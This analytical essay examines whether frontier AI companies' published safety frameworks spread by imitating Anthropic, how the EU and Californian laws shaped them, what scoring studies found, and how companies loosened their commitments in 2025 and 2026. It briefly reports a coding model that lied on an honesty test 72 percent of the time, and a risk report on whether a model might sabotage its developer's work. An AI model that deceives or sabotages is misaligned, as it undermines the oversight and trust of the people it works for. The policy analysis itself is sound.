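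Pressure from rivals to publish a framework should have been strongest after March 2025. By then Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI had all published one, so a company without a framework stood out much more than it would have in 2023. If a lasting norm had formed, some of the eight companies that missed the deadline should also have published late, but none did between March and December. We would expect this if companies had responded mainly to the deadline, since the commitments set no other.

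IBM, Samsung and Inflection AI have not published frameworks, but this is plausibly weak evidence against the influence of rivals, because they do not train frontier models. That argument is less plausible for Mistral and Zhipu, which also lack frameworks but which the Future of Life Institute includes among nine leading AI companies. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, the other two companies in that group without a framework, never signed the Seoul Commitments. Companies behind the frontier also had help available, because METR offers an example framework written for them.

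Another defence is that the pull works only among companies that compete for the same recruits and customers. The American record is consistent with this, and recruitment is the channel that Amodei describes in most detail. But most of the American companies published their frameworks only after governments had set a deadline, though they were already competing with Anthropic for recruits. The geographical pattern could also be because American companies had closer contact with METR or faced more press scrutiny. At most, the pattern is compatible with a pull that took effect only because of the deadline.

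In late 2025, METR's list marked only four of the twelve frameworks, those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, as updated since publication. Most of the others were less than a year old, so this is only mild evidence that the companies had set them aside. Anthropic revised its policy often. METR's *Published company policies* records version 2.0 in October 2024, two smaller revisions in the spring of 2025, version 3.0 in February 2026 and further revisions that spring.

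The Future of Life Institute's evidence runs to 3 June 2026 and shows little change in the number of companies with a framework. Mistral and Zhipu still had none. The institute does not assess the other six companies on METR's list, so a few of them may have published one since December 2025. Any that did would have published after it became a legal duty for some developers.

### When publishing became a legal duty

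The EU acted first. Since August 2025, its AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of task. Companies can voluntarily follow the Code of Practice for these models to show that they meet those duties. Independent experts wrote the code in a process involving many interested parties, according to *European Commission publishes full list of AI companies* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection regulator, the IDPC.

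A company that signs the code's safety chapter agrees to sort each serious risk into measurable tiers defined by what the model can do. At least one tier must be above the model's current abilities, which prevents a company from using a scale whose top tier its model has already reached.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, Meta declined to sign, and the three Chinese companies in the Future of Life Institute's index took no public position. Mistral still had no published framework in June 2026. In the draft of the code current in January 2025, companies promised to make their framework available to the EU's AI Office, which supervises these models, so a company could comply with that provision without publishing its framework. If Mistral did this, it would be a success for the law, but the framework would not appear in any count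 of published ones.

California's requirement is more public. Under Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for its frontier models. The framework must describe, among other things, the thresholds the developer uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to a legal summary Mondaq published in April 2026.

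None of the duties in these laws applied yet when the twelve companies first published. But the companies could anticipate some of them, which makes it harder to credit the Paris deadline for their publishing. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, pointed out a few weeks before the summit that the second draft of the EU code already required a "Safety and Security Framework" with the core elements of the companies' own policies. A company that published in February 2025 may have been keeping its Seoul promise, preparing for the European rules, or both.

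METR's count stayed at twelve from March to December 2025, even though the AI Act's duties began in August. A company waiting for the law to apply had good reason to publish then, so the stall suggests that preparation for the law was the weaker motive, at least for publishing a first framework. The laws seem to have had more effect on companies that already had frameworks. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller versions as American and European compliance dates approached. Meta had refused to sign the European code, so the code alone cannot explain why it replaced its first framework with an Advanced AI Scaling Framework. California's law is a more likely reason.

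### Do the laws count as companies following Anthropic?

A company legally required to publish a safety framework would do so whether or not it cared what Anthropic did. A law that binds every competitor also removes the risk of moving first. Publishing under such a law therefore provides almost no evidence about whether a company would follow a competitor's example voluntarily.

The same problem affects frameworks that began as voluntary. Before 2026, OpenAI could have withdrawn its framework, so its decision to keep it was some evidence that it still saw value in it. Since January 2026, a large frontier developer that withdrew its framework would be breaking California law, so the survival of these documents no longer shows that a norm among companies has lasted. The parts that go beyond what the law requires are better evidence, since a company can still drop those.

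Defenders of the voluntary policies reasonably reply that the laws require frameworks because companies had shown what one looked like. California's definition of a framework centres on capability thresholds, which were the core of Anthropic's policy in 2023, and the European code has the same general structure. METR had hoped from the start that voluntary policies would serve as a testbed for rules. When companies signed the Seoul Commitments, Dan Hendrycks, then a safety adviser to xAI, said the commitments would help lay the foundation for domestic regulation. If Anthropic's policy made those laws possible, it may have constrained its competitors more through them than it could have by example alone.

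This reply is partly right, but Anthropic deserves less credit than it suggests. METR proposed the idea, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote different versions, and the British government had its own version within weeks of Anthropic's. Lawmakers could have taken the idea from any of them. Pistillo notes that researchers had criticized the companies' frameworks as too vague and too different from one another, and that the draft European code asked for clearly defined risk tiers, comparable between companies where possible. The drafters seem to have started from the companies' policies but thought them inadequate.

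Legislation also mostly adopted the form of a framework. Under the provision that METR quotes, California requires a developer to describe "thresholds used by the large frontier developer" and to comply with its own framework, but the developer chooses the thresholds. The law therefore makes a company's promises binding without deciding how much it must promise, which gives a company that expects strict enforcement a reason to promise less. The early voluntary policies may have helped spread a duty to publish and keep promises while doing little to spread promises that require companies to give anything up.

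Voluntary frameworks did not lead to law everywhere. The British government did more than any other to promote them, and the government elected in 2024 had promised a law on the development of frontier AI. Ritchie and colleagues found that Britain still had none by July 2025. Voluntary promises may relieve the pressure to legislate, though the evidence for this is thin because governments delay bills for many reasons. If they do, that is a drawback to weigh against their contribution to the laws in California and Europe.

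## What scoring studies found in the frameworks and in company conduct

Counting published frameworks gives Cohere's the same weight as Anthropic's. Several research groups have compared the frameworks, and a few have checked what the companies then did. If competition makes careless companies act more like careful ones, later frameworks should include the strongest parts of earlier ones, and the gap between the leaders and the rest should narrow.

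### Which elements the frameworks share

In its December 2025 comparison, METR listed nine elements and marked which of twelve companies' frameworks contained each. All twelve include safeguards for released models, accountability and updating, and all but Naver's include protection of model weights. Nine companies set conditions for holding back a release, and nine stated when or how often they would test. Only seven said they would try to draw out a model's full abilities during testing. Without that effort, a company can conclude that a dangerous model is harmless.

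By a tally of METR's entries, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42 each had all nine elements. Amazon had eight, Magic seven, xAI six, Naver and Nvidia five, and Cohere four. Apart from xAI, Anthropic's most direct competitors had all nine, as we would expect if they had followed its example. But most of these companies also build very capable models, so they have more reason than Cohere or Naver to plan for dangerous ones.

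The companies differed more in which dangers they covered. Most planned for biological weapons and cyberattacks, but only six planned for AI that automates AI research. Meta and G42 covered only cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, while Cohere covered harms such as malware and child sexual exploitation. Meta has since caught up with its rivals by adding provisions on loss of control, meaning AI that escapes human direction, but it did so as legal deadlines approached. The Future of Life Institute called Meta's provisions a constructive attempt, although its reviewers judged the whole industry's efforts on such risks "entirely inadequate".

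METR's comparison shows whether an element is present, not how much it demands. xAI's hedged thresholds count as much as Anthropic's.

### How firm the promises are

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the nonprofit SaferAI, scores the strength of the same twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and how it governs its own decisions, and these four areas count equally. A framework earns 0 percent on a criterion it does not mention and 100 percent for an exemplary commitment. A company that writes "we may consider" earns less than one that writes "we will".

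Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33. G42 scored 24, Meta 21 and Google DeepMind 20. Cohere scored lowest with 8, and the median was 18. The scores are low partly because the researchers chose an aspirational standard from industries with decades of practice.

A company that adopted the best existing provision from any AI company's framework on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median company's score. The gap is widest in governance, where the best provisions together would earn 75 percent and the median company earns 20. Companies could copy much of this from banks, airlines or one another's frameworks, but most had not. In risk analysis, even the best provisions together would earn only 39 percent, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to set a measurable limit on some of these risks.

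On the security measures criterion, Amazon scored 74 percent, the highest of the twelve. It described its measures over nearly three pages, named specific encryption standards and explained how it would decide whether the protection was sufficient. xAI, which wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards", scored 0 percent. An auditor could check whether Amazon uses the encryption it named, but nobody outside xAI could show that it had broken its promise, because xAI decides what is appropriate. METR's table nevertheless counts both companies as covering the security of model weights. Amazon's high score is weak evidence that rivals influenced it, because a large cloud provider probably had much of this material already.

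Vague wording is common in the promises that could cost companies the most. Many companies say they would act if a model gave attackers "meaningful uplift" but do not define "meaningful." Meta promised to reduce certain risks to "moderate levels" but did not define "moderate." No company set a numerical limit on how often attackers may get past its safeguards, such as fewer than 1 percent of attempts.

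SaferAI gave Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI its highest scores, 50 percent each, for committing to stop development when safeguards are inadequate. The other eight companies scored 25 percent or less. METR had found conditions for halting development in eight frameworks, so SaferAI considered the conditions weak at five of the companies that had them. Despite its higher score, xAI said only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if it judged the risks "material and unjustifiable". Even where the trigger is fairly clear, executives usually decide whether it applies. OpenAI's leaders can act without the internal group that advises them on safety.

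SaferAI's researchers conclude that the frameworks currently work better as tools for internal experimentation than as promises to outsiders. They accept that flexible wording may be sensible while the science is young, but such wording also makes it easy for a company to match a rival's framework.

### Whether rivals copied Anthropic's distinctive provisions

SaferAI's scores allow a rough test of whether Anthropic's more unusual provisions reappear in other companies' frameworks. The table shows four provisions that scored well in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025.

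| Provision | Anthropic | Closest other companies | The rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing at fixed intervals of time and of computing power | 100% | Naver 90% | Seven companies at 10% or less |
| A named executive responsible for the policy | 75% | Cohere, G42 and Microsoft 25% | Eight companies at 0% |
| An oversight body besides the board | 75% | Google DeepMind 10% | Ten companies at 0% |
| Outside reviews of compliance | 75% | G42 90%, OpenAI 50% | Nine companies at 25% or less |

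Most of these provisions did not spread. The oversight body is a weak test of whether rivals follow Anthropic, because its Long-Term Benefit Trust is part of its corporate structure and a rival could not easily add one. But any company can appoint an officer or set a testing schedule. Anthropic's 2023 policy included both, and its main rivals had been able to read it for about two years by the time of SaferAI's study.

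Naver and G42 most resemble Anthropic on testing intervals and outside reviews, but neither is among its main rivals. Naver promised to test every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold, which looks like a version of Anthropic's rule. G42, like Anthropic, also lets employees report breaches anonymously. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework, so G42's similarity to Anthropic may have come through an adviser rather than through competition.

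OpenAI may have met the same needs differently. SaferAI gave it 90 percent each for its Safety Advisory Group and for a board committee that can reverse management's decisions. These bodies share some functions with Anthropic's officer and trust. It is harder to see Google DeepMind as a follower, since it scored 12 percent on governance overall, below the median, and named no executive responsible for its framework.

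Companies outside the frontier group, which SaferAI defines as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta, hold the top score on 16 of the 65 criteria. This might mean that the leaders could learn from smaller companies. SaferAI's researchers also suggest that a company further from the frontier can write an ambitious promise because it faces less pressure to carry it out. In that case, some of the best commitments in these frameworks would be adopted only on paper.

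### What companies did after promising the White House

AI companies began making promises to the White House in July 2023, before any framework existed, so researchers have had more time to check them. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored sixteen signatories on their conduct through 31 December 2024. The eight commitments covered adversarial testing, information sharing, security of model weights, rewards for outsiders who report flaws, labelling of AI-generated content, public reporting, research on societal risks, and work on major social problems.

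The researchers divided these into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point if its own public documents showed it had met the indicator. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator and agreed on about 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple was last with 13 percent, although it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The average was 53 percent.

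Companies did best on what they would have done anyway. All sixteen reported what their models can do, and Wang and colleagues note that the market already encourages this. On the security of model weights, eleven scored zero and the average was 17 percent. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9 percent, but its company scores fit the lower figure.) Some companies may protect their weights well without disclosing it, because describing the protection could help a thief. Only the reporting commitment required public disclosure, so a zero on security shows only that a company disclosed nothing about it.

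Companies earned other points too easily. Labelling had the highest average, 92 percent, partly because companies with no audio or image models satisfied it without doing anything. The eight companies that had such models averaged 84 percent. The researchers gave credit for a constructive step even when the company's other conduct worked against it. Meta's partnerships with child-protection organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

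The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for the eight that signed that September. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safe development of frontier AI, averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other ten companies. These differences alone do not show that joining a group of careful companies makes a company more careful.

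The two patterns largely overlap, however, because the July signatories were the forum's six members plus Inflection AI. Inflection, the only early signatory outside the forum, scored 37 percent, below the average of the companies that signed in September, so its score gives no sign that signing early improved a company's conduct.

The six members probably differed from the others before they signed anything. Both groups had more than fifteen months to act and publish before the cutoff, so Wang and colleagues doubt that the first group's extra time explains the gap. They suggest that its business practices already matched the commitments better. The July text supports this, since it named GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2, all products of companies in the first group, which therefore already had models to test and report on. The researchers also think some commitments, such as securing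 model weights, fit poorly with companies that mostly do not develop models, such as Palantir and Scale AI, which signed in September.

The forum may still have had some influence. It published technical reports meant partly to help members keep voluntary commitments. It also raised its members' scores directly. Companies can earn one indicator by sharing information about risks through a forum, and most of the seven that earned it did so through their membership. That indicator accounts for about 3 points of the 34-point gap. To separate the forum's influence from the kind of company that joins it, Wang and colleagues would need scores for the same companies before July 2023, or scores for similar companies that never signed, and they have neither. They recommend that future commitments require companies to report what they did, partly to clarify whether a promise changed anything.

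### Whether the gap narrowed

The earliest scoring followed the British government's request for companies' safety policies in autumn 2023. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues compared six companies' answers with the 42 practices the government had recommended, in *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, published by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. Fifteen researchers gave each company two points for meeting a practice and one for possibly meeting it. Anthropic scored 82 percent, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75, OpenAI 74, Amazon 58 and Meta 48.

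The reviewers hoped that such comparisons would encourage a race to the top. Amazon and Meta had the lowest scores and so the most to gain from catching up, but their poor public grades apparently did little to speed them up, since neither published a framework until after the Seoul summit.

These scores are far higher than SaferAI's because the 2023 reviewers used an easier list and counted a doubtful case as half a success, not because the companies got worse in between. Every company met the practice on safety research, which the reviewers took as a sign that the government had worded it too loosely.

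Comparing editions of the same index is a better way to measure change. For its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute asked seven outside experts to grade the nine companies on 37 indicators of conduct and documents. Anthropic came first with 2.66 on a scale where an A is 4.0, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Of the eight companies also graded in the winter 2025 edition, only Meta improved. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud kept their grades, while OpenAI, xAI, DeepSeek and Z.ai fell.

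This is mild evidence against convergence. The institute added indicators on military use and major safety incidents, and a new expert joined the panel, so some grades may have changed because of these revisions. The graders are also not neutral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their models' weights and leave safety controls to the businesses using them.

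One company does seem to have followed another on one practice, publishing its whistleblowing policy. In summer 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that only OpenAI had published its policy on how staff can report wrongdoing. By June 2026, Anthropic had published one as well. But new laws on frontier AI took effect between those dates, and publishing a policy takes little effort. The institute's reviewers also found that OpenAI's record of handling complaints did not match its policy.

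The 2026 index also allows a crude comparison with companies that made no promise. Four companies had no framework. Z.ai and Mistral, which had signed the Seoul Commitments, scored 0.88 and 0.33, while Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, which had not, scored 0.87 and 0.47. Signing made no visible difference to the scores of companies that then failed to publish a framework. This is weak evidence, because it covers only four companies, and three of them are subject to Chinese regulation that the reviewers took into account.

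Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind lead most of these rankings, but the rankings are not fully independent. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its section on frameworks. It also drew on AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by Zach Stein-Perlman, who was one of the 2023 reviewers. The scorers sometimes disagreed when they judged different things. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent, while SaferAI put Meta a point ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta's text contained more explicit commitments.

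### Late and missing safety reports

Outsiders can most easily detect a broken commitment when a company has promised to publish something. xAI committed in its framework to sharing its test results, but in July 2025 it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report such results. SaferAI cites this as an example of a company not following through.

Grok 4 also scored above the thresholds for hacking ability in xAI's draft framework of February 2025, according to AI Lab Watch. xAI published its final framework in August, a month after releasing Grok 4, and left those thresholds out. SaferAI found no justification for the change, though a company trying to keep its standing beside more careful rivals would have had a reason to explain it. This does not prove that xAI removed the thresholds because Grok 4 had crossed them.

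A report published on release day can still come too late for risks that arise inside the company. OpenAI was the only company to tell the Future of Life Institute how the timing of its outside testing related to its own staff's use of new models. It said that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". The other companies did not say, so they may do the same or worse. OpenAI exposed itself to criticism by disclosing more, which shows how a scoring system that relies on disclosure can discourage it.

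Uplift trials measure how much better people perform a dangerous task with a model's help. Anthropic had used them on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an earlier model, to see how much it could help novices with biological work. The trials are slow and expensive, and if competition spread demanding safety practices, rivals should have begun running them on their best models. By the institute's account, no company had run one on its assessed flagship model by June 2026.

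The institute cannot verify what companies report and has to assume they are telling the truth. Very few outsiders have looked further, although METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot on the risks of AI agents working inside companies, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. California now allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework. What counts as a violation remains unclear, and a prosecutor would find it much easier to show that a company had missed a testing date than that its security was not "appropriate".

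## How commitments were loosened in 2025 and 2026

A company can avoid breaking a promise in its safety framework by rewriting the promise first. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all revised their frameworks between October 2024 and April 2025, and all three revised versions contained a competitor clause that could apply in an ordinary commercial race. In February 2026, Anthropic went further and withdrew its general promise to pause. If one company's restraint can lead its rivals to follow, a company that loosens its promises might also lead them to loosen theirs, or it might be following them. The order of the changes helps to show which company influenced which.

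### The changes in order

Anthropic's first policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. Williams and Freund note that the second version, which took effect in October 2024, broadened that clause. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection and in a way that seriously endangered the world. It reasoned that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the danger from AI systems, including its own, and press the US government to regulate.

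Under the same revision, reaching the 2023 policy's threshold for autonomous abilities led to more testing instead of stricter safeguards. Anthropic also lengthened the testing interval from three months to six and dropped the sixfold buffer, which it said it could not yet measure with confidence. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest tests three days late and had not designed one set of them to establish the buffer.

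| Date | Company | Change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Broadens its competitor clause and weakens the autonomy alarm |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Makes its use of some safeguards depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones |
| By mid-March 2025 | Meta | Publishes a first framework that judges a model partly by what it adds to existing dangers |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | Drops its promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance |
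| April 2025 | OpenAI | Allows itself to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Excludes more insiders from the threats its level-3 security must stop |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Withdraws its general promise to pause |

Before adjusting its requirements under its clause, OpenAI would confirm that the risks had really changed. It would also acknowledge the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind argued that some safeguards do little for society unless all the relevant developers apply them. Meta had no explicit clause of this kind, but it asked whether a model would uniquely enable a catastrophic attack, so if a rival released an equally dangerous model, Meta could judge its own model less risky without changing its framework.

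Anthropic's stated reasons for its 2025 edits did not involve competitors. In March it abandoned its 2023 promise to define level 4 before building level-3 models, arguing that dangerous abilities do not arrive in distinct levels. In May it decided that level-3 security did not have to stop a sophisticated insider, meaning someone who has, or can request, standing access to the systems that process model weights. Anthropic reasoned that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people bypassing a model's safeguards, which theft by a few employees would hardly affect. That is plausible, but the change also made the standard easier to meet in the month when Anthropic first applied it.

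Companies also loosened their commitments by the way they interpreted them. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes three cases found by the Midas Project, an advocacy group that tracks such promises. In one, from February 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable in cybersecurity but did not apply all the safeguards that its framework seemed to require. The company called the wording ambiguous and said those safeguards were meant only for models that could also act on their own for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure.

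Google promised in its framework to run new tests after a material increase in performance. That same month, it updated its Deep Think mode, which scored 85 percent on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31 percent. Google first said the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so its tests of that model still applied, and then said it had run additional ones. Gallagher suspects the mode was running on a new model, because Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro seven days after the update. xAI promised not to release a model that lied more than half the time on a particular honesty test. A week later, xAI released a coding model that lied 72 percent of the time and argued that the limit did not apply to coding.

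In Gallagher's account, the company did not defend itself by pointing to a rival in any of these cases. Reinterpreting a standard is easier than invoking a competitor clause, which requires the company to admit that it is lowering its standards.

### When Anthropic would still pause

The version of Anthropic's policy in force until February 2026 did not require certainty that a model was safe. If a model needed level-3 safeguards that were not ready, Anthropic could use interim measures that gave the same assurance. If it could not, it would withdraw the model from use or delete its weights. It would also pause training any model at least as capable until its security met the standard. Anthropic expected that such strong restrictions would "rarely be necessary".

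Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaces this with two narrower promises to delay, both in an appendix on competitors. The first applies if Anthropic has built or is about to build a "highly capable" model and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". Anthropic would then "delay AI development and deployment as needed" to make a strong argument that it had contained catastrophic risk, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

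The second applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make that argument about its own model. Anthropic would then delay until, as far as it could tell, its protections matched theirs.

A model counts as "highly capable" only if it can compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In its earlier policy, Anthropic estimated that this would mean about a thousandfold increase in effective compute within a year. A model that could help a team of experts design a new biological weapon would not trigger either promise unless it also met this standard. Against that danger, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as its existing level-3 ones. It lists tougher security only as a recommendation for the whole industry.

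Press accounts describe the change differently. According to Semafor, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause if its models' capability "far outstripped safety research", and had previously promised to stop unless it was certain that the AI would be safe. The old policy actually required a specific set of safeguards once a model reached a specific threshold, and some conditional promises to delay remain. But readers who concluded that Anthropic would no longer pause on its own in most circumstances were right.

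In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (April 2026), Mowshowitz first describes the new position as a willingness to release potentially unsafe models if someone else did so first. He later says that Anthropic is now prepared to cross the thresholds first, which is closer to the policy's text. If a rival is close to building a highly capable model but has not yet done so, and Anthropic lacks strong evidence that the rival is careful, neither promise applies. Anthropic clarified in an April 2026 revision that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, but it had always had that freedom, and the clarification does not commit it to pausing.

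### What a conditional promise is worth

A company can make its restraint conditional without giving up on restraint. In the two-company game described earlier, a company gets 5.5 if it goes fast while its rival is careful, 4 if both are careful, 2 if both go fast, and 0.5 if it alone is careful. Suppose the leader can see its rival's choice before making its own, and promises to be careful only if the rival is. The rival then gets 4 if it is careful. If it goes fast, the leader does too, and the rival gets only 2. The rival therefore does better by being careful, even if no recruits or customers penalize haste. If the leader instead promised to be careful unconditionally, the rival could get 5.5 by going fast.

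This depends on how well the leader can tell a careful rival from one that only pretends to be careful. Let *d* be the probability that it catches a pretender, and *r* the probability that it recognizes a careful rival. Pretending gives the rival an average payoff of 2*d* + 5.5(1 − *d*). Being careful gives it 4*r* + 0.5(1 − *r*), because a rival that the leader fails to recognize is careful while the leader goes fast. Being careful is the better choice only if *r* + *d* exceeds about 1.43. If *r* and *d* are equal, each must be more than about 71 percent. Below that, the rival does better by pretending, and the promise gives it no reason to slow down.

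Anthropic's second promise has the form of this bargain, but its terms make *r* low. Demanding strong evidence helps catch pretenders, but it also rules out careful companies that cannot document their care. Requiring it for every competitor makes the condition even harder to meet. If there were four careful rivals and each had an independent 80 percent chance of convincing Anthropic, all four would succeed only 41 percent of the time. Anthropic concedes that it will often not have enough information to know whether its conditions hold. It hopes that other developers will invest in "legible demonstrations" of their safety, as it intends to do.

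The first promise, which applies when Anthropic has a clear lead, requires nothing of rivals and so cannot encourage them to be careful. It resembles the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leading team takes only as much care as its lead allows. Anthropic would also struggle to verify whether it had such a lead, because rivals use new models internally before anyone outside knows of them.

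Anthropic's 2024 and 2026 policies both attached conditions to its restraint, but they differ in what they require when Anthropic is unsure about its rivals. Under the 2024 clause, Anthropic kept its safeguards unless it concluded that a rival was behaving dangerously. Under the 2026 policy, it has no duty to delay unless it establishes that it is well ahead or that all its rivals are safe. Anthropic can therefore now proceed when it cannot tell what its rivals are doing, whereas the old clause required caution. For now, the new promise is closer to an escape clause than to a reciprocal commitment, although the pledges that companies made in autumn 2026 to admit outside evaluators could change this by making the condition easier to check.

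Another provision commits Anthropic to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it has strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better than its own and could adopt it at similar or lower cost. Williams and Freund think this provision supports a race to the top and encourages other companies to copy it. It would spread low-cost improvements, but Anthropic does not promise to delay anything to adopt them.

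### Who moved first

If competitor clauses spread by imitation, Anthropic was a more likely source than OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Anthropic broadened its own clause four months before Google DeepMind's appeared and six months before OpenAI's, although both companies had theirs before Anthropic withdrew its general promise to pause. METR may also have been the common source, since Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to acknowledge any loosening, as in the clause METR suggested in 2023.

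Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, has said he began pushing for it in February 2025, two months before OpenAI published its clause. OpenAI's wording is therefore unlikely to have prompted the rewrite, although it may have made the change easier to defend a year later.

Anthropic justified loosening its promise by what rivals might do, and did not cite what they had written. Version 3.0 argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Gallagher, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, spoke to TIME of competitors "blazing ahead". But Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

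The other reasons Anthropic gave were uncertain measurements, slow government action and the difficulty of meeting the highest safety levels alone. On the last point, it cited a report on protecting model weights from the research organisation RAND, which describes the strictest security standard as "currently not possible". These reasons mostly depend on competition too. In 2025, Anthropic did not know whether its models had crossed the threshold for biological weapons, and it applied level-3 safeguards anyway because the burden was manageable. Uncertainty becomes a reason to drop a precaution when the precaution is burdensome, and a pause is burdensome largely because rivals keep going. A law that bound every developer would remove most of that burden, which is why slow government action mattered.

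Anthropic's removal of one threshold illustrates how these pressures combined. On 10 February 2026, the company announced that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of one of its junior researchers. If a model could, Anthropic's policy required a detailed case that the company had reduced the risk of misaligned goals. Anthropic added that ruling out this ability with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed this threshold and kept only a much higher one. Anthropic did publish a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, so it did not escape the analysis entirely, but it never had to say publicly that a model had crossed the threshold.

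Gallagher notes that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once these became inconvenient. They reasoned that investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate safety promises that reduced returns. If so, every frontier developer faces the same pressure, and companies could loosen their promises at around the same time without copying one another. This explanation fits the record at least as well as imitation does.

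In one case, a rival plausibly followed Anthropic in loosening its commitments. Shortly before California's law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for legal purposes instead of submitting its Responsible Scaling Policy. Nathan Calvin says Anthropic was the first company to do this. According to Gallagher, the new document defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. OpenAI later published a separate governance document for the California and EU rules. It may have learned from Anthropic that it could keep its more demanding document out of the law's reach, but the law gave both companies the same incentive to do so.

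### Whether the rigid promises were a mistake

When Anthropic released version 3.0, it reviewed its own theory and concluded that the policy had worked as an internal discipline, because having to meet the level-3 standard pushed staff to build better filters for dangerous biological content. It also credited the policy with informing laws in California, New York and the EU, and with leading OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt their own frameworks "within a few months". That description fits OpenAI, which took three months, better than Google DeepMind, which took eight. Anthropic added that some companies had built biological filters similar to its own. These filters are better evidence of influence than published frameworks, since they cost money and sometimes block legitimate users. However, companies whose models had similar abilities would have needed such filters anyway.

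Anthropic was more negative about its hope that, when a model crossed a threshold, it could apply safeguards itself and use the evidence to persuade governments and rivals to act too. The test results were too ambiguous for this, and more powerful models were available by the time the long laboratory trial on biological risk ended. Safety made little headway in US federal politics, where the emphasis moved to competitiveness. By Anthropic's own account, its example led others to produce similar documents but did not lead to joint action at the thresholds.

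Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, thinks that hard commitments were a mistake for reasons beyond competition. If a company promises to meet a standard that it cannot reach, its staff either waste effort on it or meet only the letter of the rule. Gallagher reports that Karnofsky described "an enormous amount of pressure" to judge that models lacked dangerous abilities, though Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable calls. He expects ambitious but achievable goals to drive more work. He also doubts that a pause by one company would currently lead rivals to pause too, because some companies close behind the frontier would treat it as an opportunity.

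Version 3.0 relies on three substitutes. Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals on which it grades itself, and a Risk Report every three to six months that covers its public models and some internal ones. If Anthropic justifies continuing partly because competitors pose similar risks, the report must compare Anthropic's safeguards with theirs and explain what the company has done to seek regulation. Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve that report. The third substitute is outside review, which is required only if a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version.

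In April 2026, Anthropic gave the trust the power to request outside review and approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still has a section on external review and an appendix on competitors.

It is too early to say whether these substitutes achieve more than the old promises did. Anthropic announced on 2 April that it had met two of its roadmap goals, less than six weeks after publishing them. One was to launch a set of ambitious security projects, and the other was to write an internal report on data retention. These are useful steps, but they are much easier than securing a model against attack by a state.

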